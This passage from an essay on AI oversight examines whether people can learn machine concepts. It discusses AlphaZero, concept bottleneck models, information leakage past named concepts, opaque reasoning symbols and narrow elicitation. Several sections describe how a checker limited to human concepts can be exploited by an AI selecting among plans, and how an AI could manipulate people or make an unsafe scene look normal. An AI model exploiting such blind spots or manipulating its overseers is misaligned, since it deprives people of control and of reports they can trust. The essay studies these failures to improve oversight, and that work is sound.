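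The study is therefore modest evidence that people can learn to apply a machine's concept. The players explained individual moves but not the concept. The study also did not test whether they could check that the concept was used correctly. The researchers could have tested this by including positions where AlphaZero's plan fails, such as the queen sacrifice with the black pawn on its starting square, and asking the players to tell the good uses from the bad.

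### What chess makes easy

A chess player can find out in seconds whether a new idea works, by having a strong program evaluate the position. In most sciences, feedback is slower. If an AI had a concept that predicted which cancer patients would survive five years on a new drug, a doctor who practised using it on four patients would wait five years to learn whether the predictions were right. Chess also has ratings that measure skill, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

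AlphaZero and the grandmasters who learned from it also shared many concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could calculate many human chess concepts accurately from the network's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. This fits Wentworth's view that different minds settle on many of the same concepts. So the grandmasters could learn the bishop manoeuvre as a new use of weaknesses and sacrifices, which they had studied since childhood. Because they already knew these parts, their results are little evidence about teaching a concept whose parts are all unfamiliar.

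Even in chess, human and AI concepts may overlap less in the layers that matter most to a network's play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that account for its stronger play. If half the test positions contain the concept, guessing would score 50 per cent. The deeper layers might still contain these concepts in a form the tests couldn't detect, or they might have replaced them with others. Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's new concepts in its late layers, partly because they expected more complex ideas there.

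### New words for machine concepts

The chess study used puzzles so that nobody had to put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas, so a new concept may need its own term. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (who had also worked on the AlphaZero study) argued more generally that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary. They think people should coin words both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something. In chess, a name for the pattern behind one particular move would be too narrow, and "good move" would be too broad.

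Later that year, they and a colleague tried this on language models, which store each word as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. They added a made-up word and trained only its list, leaving the model's billions of other numbers unchanged. The training examples were answers with some property, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Afterwards, when a request included the new word, the model gave answers with that property.

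The researchers also asked the model what the new word meant. To test its explanation, they replaced the word with the explanation in a request and checked whether the answers still had the property. They had trained one word on incorrect answers, and the model said it meant, roughly, answers that aren't complete, coherent or meaningful. This is only partly right, because an incorrect answer can be complete and coherent, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

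The model also sometimes offered synonyms that worked only for machines. People would see no connection between these words and the property, but putting one in a request affected the model in much the same way as the new word did. An explanation can therefore pass the replacement test and still teach people nothing, so finding out whether people have understood it requires testing them.

In these experiments, people could use a new word and check its effect by reading the answers, which is easy when the word stands for something like brevity. But the researchers started with properties that people could already recognise, so nobody learned a new concept. A harder experiment would start with a variable inside the model that nobody recognises, attach a word to it, and test whether people who had studied some examples could predict which new examples the word applies to.

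### Reasoning in invented symbols

Developers can also let a model work out its own vocabulary, without planning for anyone to learn it. Language models usually tackle hard problems by writing out their steps, which is slow and expensive. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to use a short string of meaningless symbols instead. They added 64 symbols to each model's vocabulary and named them with letters of the alphabet.

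At first the symbols were random. Each training example contained a problem, a written solution, a string of symbols and an answer. The model could use the written solution when it processed the symbols, but not when it produced the answer, so the symbols had to carry anything useful from the solution to the answer. The researchers then removed the written solutions and trained the model to produce the symbols from the problem alone. After three rounds of this they used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the answers and training favoured the strings that led to high-scoring answers.

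The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 maths problems and counted the tokens it produced, where a token is a word, part of a word or one of the invented symbols. Using the invented symbols, the model solved 90.8 per cent of the problems with an average of 144 tokens each, including the answer. When trained to write out its steps, it solved 92.6 per cent but produced an average of 1,671 tokens. A version that received a run of identical "pause" symbols solved only 78.6 per cent, which suggests that extra time to calculate was not enough alone.

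On a harder set of problems, from a 2025 mathematics competition, the version with symbols scored 24.4 per cent and the version with written steps scored 25.6 per cent. The version with symbols produced 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these could be symbols, so more than 3,300 were ordinary text, and the model may have done much of its reasoning in that text.

The symbols carry information. Shuffling them lowered accuracy on the 500 problems from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, about the level of the original model, and cutting each string off after 32 symbols lowered it to 84.6. After training, the model also used a few symbols very often and most rarely, much as people use words. Ramji and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the model learned meaningful concepts and reused them. It is weak evidence, because random typing produces a similar pattern. The psychologist George Miller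 showed in 1957 that if someone hits keys at random and we count whatever falls between two spaces as a word, short "words" will be very common and long ones rare.

Jedlička cites this work as a sign that AI systems can develop abstract concepts that people can't immediately understand. The symbols are opaque, but the main text doesn't explain what any of them means, so it gives no reason to think that the concepts are new. The model learned the symbols from written solutions, so one of them might just be a new way to write a familiar step, such as "subtract the same amount from both sides".

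People haven't yet learned to apply, check or explain any of these symbols. Researchers could start by replacing one symbol with another in many problems and recording how the answers change. Even a complete dictionary of the symbols might not explain the model's reasoning. A string of 128 symbols chosen from 64 can hold only 768 bits, about as much as 96 typed characters, but the model can also use the thousands of internal numbers it calculates at each symbol's position.

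### Theories too large to learn

In all these studies, people dealt with small pieces of a system. Some researchers fear that people won't be able to understand whole theories made by AI. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that science could go on making good predictions but stop helping people understand the world. He compares this to chess engines, whose moves players trust because the engines win. If scientists had only a theory's predictions, they would find it harder to spot its errors, extend it by analogy or connect it with other fields. They might need AI to explain the theories that AI had produced.

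One objection is that most people have never understood advanced physics, and popular accounts of it have always been approximations. Jeannot answers that the new danger concerns specialists. If a theory rested on intermediate quantities that no person chose, scientists might be unable to argue about it or tell where it stops working.

A theory could be too large for people to learn, as well as too strange. Suppose the best account of a cell used 1,000 variables, and the effect of each one depended on all the others. There are 499,500 pairs of variables, so a biologist who learned one pair a minute for eight hours a day would need almost three years to learn them all. If the effects depended on groups of three, there would be about 166 million groups, and learning them would take more than 900 years. If no simpler account predicted nearly as well, the theory could be correct but too large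 for anyone to learn in a lifetime.

Memory is a tighter limit in one way, because people can keep only a handful of unfamiliar items in mind at once. Good concepts help by combining many items into one. A chess master can glance at a position from a real game and remember where most of the pieces stand, because they form familiar groups, but does little better than a beginner when the pieces are scattered at random. So people can learn a large theory if it breaks up into parts they can learn one at a time, but the imaginary theory of the cell has no such parts.

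People can also share the work. Mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the symmetries that Galois studied, in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. Few of them could have explained the whole proof, but every part had someone who could explain it. Computers can do some of the checking. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians could check the program and the argument around it, but many felt that the proof didn't explain why four colours are enough.

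A more hopeful reply is that people have often learned concepts they could never have invented. It took Newton and Leibniz to develop calculus, but students now learn the basics in a year. AI may often help with finding ideas, which is a different task from following them. Jedlička mentions a hypothesis that scientists overlook whole directions of research because they lack the right intuitions or combinations of methods. Some of those directions might be easy to follow once somebody pointed them out. Jeannot's essay contains a possible example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. Number theorists already knew those tools, so they could follow the argument without learning a new kind of mathematics.

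The history of calculus can't show whether people can learn an AI's concepts, because a person invented calculus, so at least one human mind could hold it. AlphaZero's concepts are a better test because they came from a machine. But a filter had already removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, keeping those that another network could learn from examples. The grandmasters' results therefore show that people can probably learn some machine concepts, but not what share of the useful ones they could learn.

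That share also depends on who is available to learn. Jeannot worries that if an AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities will train fewer students, and science will slowly lose the people who can understand and correct the AI's work. The AlphaZero study relied on players in the top 0.004 per cent of those ranked internationally, and Schut and colleagues think weaker players might need a different teaching method.

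## What happens to oversight when a useful concept has no human name

People may need years to learn an AI's concepts, and until then someone has to decide which of its plans to allow. A checker that uses only human-readable concepts can judge plans correctly on average and still approve the worst one, because the AI doesn't propose plans at random.

### A thousand battery recipes

Suppose an AI comes up with 1,000 recipes for a battery. Ten of them produce a microscopic structure that chemists have no name for. The structure stores a lot of energy, but it always catches fire within a year. A second program checks the recipes for danger. It can describe them only in terms that chemists already use, and in those terms the ten look like all the others. Since 10 of the 1,000 recipes are harmful, the program gives every recipe a 1 per cent risk of fire.

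If an inspector tested recipes chosen at random, about 1 per cent of the batteries would catch fire, as the checker predicted. But the company wants the recipe with the highest capacity. If the ten dangerous recipes all score higher than the other 990, the AI picks one of them, and the risk of fire is 100 per cent even though the checker's estimate is still 1 per cent.

The checker's average error is zero, but selecting among plans still causes the failure. The table shows how the risk depends on the link between the structure and a recipe's score. The two middle rows assume that the scores for both kinds of recipe follow bell curves with the same spread.

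| Effect of the structure on a recipe's score | Checker's rating | True risk of the chosen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Raises it by one standard deviation | 1% | about 15% |
| Raises it by two standard deviations | 1% | about 67% |
| Puts it above every other recipe | 1% | 100% |

A longer search increases this risk. With 10,000 recipes, 100 of which contain the structure, the risk in the second row rises from about 15 to about 24 per cent.

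The AI can favour the ten recipes only if it can tell them apart from the rest. If it had to predict capacity from the same terms as the checker, it would pick one of the ten only 1 time in 100, no more often than chance, but it would also miss the extra capacity. Restricting the AI in this way would offer no protection if the company built all 1,000 batteries and kept whichever stored the most energy.

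### Predicting only through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, put this restriction into a neural network. The first part of the model looks at an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", from 0 to 1. The second part predicts the species from those scores. The training data must therefore label each photograph with the correct concepts as well as the species.

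Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes three ways to train such a model. Developers can train the two parts independently, so that the second part learns from the true concept labels. They can train the first part and then train the second on its scores. Or they can train both together to minimise

L = L_task + λ L_concept

where L_task measures errors about the species, L_concept measures errors about the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Users can also correct the finished model. A radiologist who sees bone spurs that it missed can change that score, and the model then updates its diagnosis.

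A model restricted to a list of named concepts loses more accuracy when the list omits something the task requires. For example, it will struggle to recognise reptiles if the list omits scales. Espinosa Zarlenga tested models on a standard set of bird photographs with a list of only 22 concepts. A model that used only those concepts identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while one that could also use 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3 per cent.

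In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues tested models with a known concept missing. The models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by their body parts. It mattered whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat, but the models' list of concepts instead named six of the ten specific foot shapes. About 40 per cent of the test robots had an unlisted shape. After the researchers corrected every concept score, the standard bottleneck model correctly classified 92 per cent of the robots with listed shapes, but only 77 per cent of those with unlisted ones. When the list included whether the feet were pointy or flat, the figures were 93 and 91 per cent. Corrections couldn't close the gap without that concept, because the model had no score for it.

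### Information that leaks through the names

A model can also get around the bottleneck. Suppose it scores "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. If C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the model's version of it and Y is the species, the concept leaks information about the species when

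I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it classify the person as male. Leakage like this is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model perform worse. The paper tests for it by training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that extra information directly, but validates its measure mainly on synthetic data.

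One way to reduce leakage is to round every score to yes or no before the second part uses it, as some models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. But rounding can make a model much less accurate if it has come to depend on the unrounded scores. In the robot experiments, when an AI system supplied the concept labels instead of people, the standard model was right 71.9 per cent of the time. Replacing its scores with the labels it was supposed to predict lowered this to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to yes or no, so the model must have been relying on information that rounding removed.

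They also looked inside a model designed to carry extra information alongside each concept. It had encoded the unlisted foot shapes, because a simple classifier trained on robots with those feet could identify the shape with 99 per cent accuracy. But classifiers trained on the listed shapes were only 30 to 90 per cent accurate on the unlisted ones. An overseer who had learned to read this model from familiar cases could therefore have misread the unfamiliar ones, even though the model had encoded them.

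Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. He calls it benign if each concept's own information stays where people can correct it and the leaked information covers only what the list leaves out. To encourage this, he penalises the model for any errors that remain after it receives all the true concept labels. The model with 500 unnamed numbers, trained this way, responded well to corrections and used the named concepts much as the strict model did. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, while two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.45.

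He concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from a much weaker model. This is persuasive for identifying birds but less reassuring for the battery recipes, because information about the dangerous structure would go into the unnamed numbers. An overseer can learn little from the five largest weights about what the other 517 inputs do together, and those inputs evidently change many of the answers. The strict model misses more facts, but an overseer can at least see everything that affected its prediction.

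### When a missing concept distorts the known ones

So far the named concepts have been incomplete but correct. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, argue that a missing concept can also make the known ones misleading. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but diving deep into the ocean can bring the traveller closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the traveller can't reconcile the two distances.

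To detect such cases in a neural network, Parisini and colleagues compare the known concepts with unnamed features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the first one's internal numbers. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, from −1 to 1, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unnamed feature. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

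For example, if S₁ is −0.8 and S₂ is −0.5, both known concepts tend to fall when the feature rises, so we would expect them to rise and fall together. But if Z is −0.3, one tends to fall when the other rises. The frustration is the size of S₁ × S₂, here 0.4, for the feature that contradicts the pair most strongly. A difference between two concepts affects their similarity only to the extent that it changes the model's prediction in cases where the model is unsure.

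Under simplifying assumptions, they also derive the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the known concepts alone. With one known concept and one hidden one that matter equally, the formula can be reduced to

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan[(1 + ρ)/s]

where ρ is the correlation between the two if each has a variance of 1, and s is the standard deviation of everything that the known concept can't predict. If s is 1, the accuracy is 75 per cent when the concepts are unrelated and 81 per cent when ρ is 0.5, because the known concept then partly stands in for the hidden one. When ρ is −0.5, the two pull against each other and the accuracy falls to 65 per cent.

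In 600 synthetic datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concepts contradicted the relationships among the known ones than when they reinforced those relationships. Ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases, so the task hadn't become harder. The bottleneck models also predicted the known concepts less accurately and distorted the relationships between them. This is probably because the researchers trained the concept predictor and the task predictor together, which rewards a model for using a known concept to carry information about a hidden one. The known concepts would then keep their familiar names but no longer behave as an overseer expected.

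The tests on real data provide weaker evidence. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and the strength of the sentiment as the missing one. The other was to tell gulls from terns. In both, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two, with a p-value of 0.0488, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the ten comparisons in each task used largely the same training data. The researchers had also removed the missing concepts on purpose, so those concepts already had human names. Nobody has yet shown that the method can lead people to a concept they lacked.

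### What overseers can do without the concept

The simplest response is to accept weaker predictions. Developers could make the battery AI plan only in chemists' terms, so that it could no longer seek out the unnamed structure. In the bird test, a strict bottleneck lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable for some uses, but a competitor who removes the restriction can build a better battery.

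People could also add the concept to their vocabulary, but they would have to find it first. According to *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, from the company Guide Labs, its language model Steerling-8B breaks its internal representations into about 33,000 concepts that people had named, about 100,000 that the model found on its own, and a remainder that fits neither group. If a person needed ten minutes to understand each of the 100,000, the work would take about eight years full-time, and the dangerous structure could still be in the remainder. The company says in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. If outside tests confirm this, sorting a model's concepts may reduce performance less than the bird results suggest, partly because the model can still use the concepts without names.

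A third option is to check only a narrow property that doesn't depend on the cause, as Guaranteed Safe AI proposes doing with a mathematical model. Engineers could fit each battery with a switch that disconnects it above 60 °C. This may prevent a fire without anyone understanding the structure, if the battery heats up slowly before catching fire and disconnecting it helps. The switch would be useless if the structure released a poisonous gas instead.

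Overseers could also let the checker abstain when it is uncertain, as a Scientist AI would by answering "unknown". Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with models that checked completed Sudoku boards, using 27 concepts such as "row 5 contains every digit once". The models had to be correct on 99 per cent of the boards they judged, and they passed the boards they didn't judge to a person. The standard bottleneck model judged about 80 per cent of the boards when the images were clear, but only 59 per cent when they were blurry, although its accuracy on each concept had fallen by only a few percentage points. Small errors add up across 27 concepts. If a model is right about each concept 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets at least one concept wrong on 24 per cent of boards. At 97 per cent accuracy, that rises to 56 per cent of boards.

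Abstaining doesn't help with the battery recipes, because the checker rates them all as equally risky. It must either reject all 1,000 or let the dangerous ten through. The checker would have more information about the robots. All six concepts about feet were false for a robot with an unlisted shape, and a checker could treat that combination as a warning because it never occurred in training. It would then refer about 40 per cent of the robots to a person.

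### Asking only about familiar facts

The checker in the battery example tried to work out the danger from the recipe's named ingredients. But people can ask about a fire without having a word for its cause. If the AI's own model predicts that the battery will catch fire, the company only needs an honest answer to the question "Will this battery burn anyone?"

Narrow elicitation, as Christiano and colleagues call it, requires an AI to answer questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts, so important events can happen that nobody knows how to ask about. Christiano and colleagues still think there is a good chance narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

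Their argument starts from the idea that people don't have to decide now what the best future would be. People need AI to keep them safe and give them room to become wiser, so their future selves can decide. As long as things are going well, it should be clear whether people are safe. If it is no longer clear whether they are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

The AI therefore has to distinguish the ordinary explanation of why people look safe from all the others. The people on camera might be a moving picture, actors or machines, or tiny computers might control their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. The AI can say that the cause is beyond human understanding, or even that the scene looks normal by chance, as long as it doesn't claim the ordinary explanation is true.

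This can work even if the AI's concepts are very different from ours. Suppose it describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no concept of a lasting object. When we ask whether a chair is the one we sat on a minute ago, it should still say yes if nothing has happened to the chair and no if someone has swapped it for an identical copy. This can sometimes work even when the human concept is wrong. People who blame flu on "miasma", or bad air, could ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. The AI should roughly say yes if the guests caught a virus, because the virus causes the pattern that people call miasma, and no if someone poisoned them. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are less clear when the human concept is wrong.

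Questions about the near future don't tell an AI what to do about the distant future. One proposal for handling this is a chain of delegation. You ask about versions of yourself who might exist in 24 hours under different plans, and choose the one you would most trust to make decisions, perhaps because that version is safe and has eaten. The AI predicts whom that person would choose, and so on. After many steps, the last person in the chain may understand matters that you can't, and the AI picks the plan that this person would prefer. The AI doesn't have to predict those preferences in detail, because for now it only has to keep people safe and preserve their options.

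Small mistakes could add up along the chain. If each daily step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that nobody could undo, the chance of at least one such error in 30 years would be about 67 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow.

Manipulation is a harder problem. Suppose you see a ten-second advertisement, chosen with superhuman skill, and five years later it has led you to devote your life to making paperclips. You would never notice anything wrong, so narrow questions wouldn't reveal the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing that advertisement with the many others that would have seemed equally harmless to you beforehand. If nearly all the others would leave you indifferent to paperclips, the AI shouldn't count your new enthusiasm as what you really want.

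But an unusual result isn't always a sign of manipulation. If people slowly went mad in any air except the mixture they evolved to breathe, most possible atmospheres would cause madness, and this method would treat sanity as the unusual result. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions similar to what people are used to. The comparison depends on the AI answering questions about things that never happened, and they aren't sure it could.

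Narrow elicitation is the most promising of these responses for the battery example, because nobody has to name the structure and the AI can keep using it. But it works only if the AI has predicted the fire, and a model that had learned only to predict capacity on the first day might not have done so. It also requires a way to rule out the human simulator, which would call the battery safe because a person would.

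### Concepts too limited to say what to protect

Everything so far assumes that people can at least name what they want to protect. Conitzer questions this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines humans who faithfully serve ants, and asks what the ants could have told them to do. He writes seven short memoirs by such humans, and in all of them things turn out badly or strangely.

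In the first, the humans do things ants might ask for, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so when a fungus arrives they watch the colonies die. In the second, the ants have rewarded the humans for killing anteaters, so the humans breed anteaters to kill. In the third, the humans study the fungus in their spare time but don't act on what they learn. In another, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information, but they can't explain infection to them. In another, they are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but never make a fungicide.

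The last two memoirs give the humans more freedom. In one, they may do anything except alter the anthill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect a single planet. In the other, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would want to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant.

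Narrow elicitation avoids some of these failures. If the ants could ask whether the colony would survive, the humans could use a fungicide, because the ants would judge the plan by its result. But the chain of delegation depends on later people understanding more than earlier ones, and later ants wouldn't. So the analogy matters most if some important facts are permanently beyond human understanding. Conitzer thinks this is likely, and notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But physicists use the theory and agree on most of its predictions, so this seems weak evidence that people couldn't make decisions about such things. He also accepts that researchers may have good reasons to study AI whose advantage over us is much smaller than ours over ants, and that some of the limited outcomes might be good enough.

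Wentworth describes a related difficulty, which he calls the pointers problem. What people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, such as whether the diamond is really in the SmartVault. An AI that serves them has to find what these variables refer to, and some refer to nothing. For example, a family might justify nearly everything it does by saying that it makes their ancestors happy, and believe that the ancestors still exist and are aware of it. An AI with an accurate model of the world would find no such ancestors. The family might drop the values that depended on them, keep the same values for other reasons, or decide that honouring the dead never required the dead to be aware of it. Making more accurate predictions wouldn't let the AI determine which of these the family would choose.

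Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, recalled that when he wrote about a similar issue in 2018, many people seemed to think an AI should use its own better concepts instead of human ones. He thought this was partly his fault, because he had written mostly about beliefs, and readers could easily imagine an AI with the same concepts as people but more accurate information. More accurate information about where the diamond is would help its owner, but if the AI replaced "diamond" with a category that gave better predictions, it might protect something she didn't want.

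The reply to both views is that an AI should start from the concepts people have, improve them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and act on the results. It could ask for clarification whenever its judgement differed too much from theirs. People can want more tables and more happiness even if neither appears in fundamental physics, and it would be surprising if almost nothing people care about survived a more accurate picture of the world.

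People have already improved concepts in this way. Doctors used to declare a patient dead when the heart and breathing stopped. That test no longer separated the cases people cared about once ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed a test based on the brain, and most countries have since accepted some version of it. Some families and religious groups still object, and they can do so because they understand what changed. An AI might propose an equally good revision of "death" or "consent" for reasons that no person could follow, and people would then have to either reject a real improvement or trust the AI.
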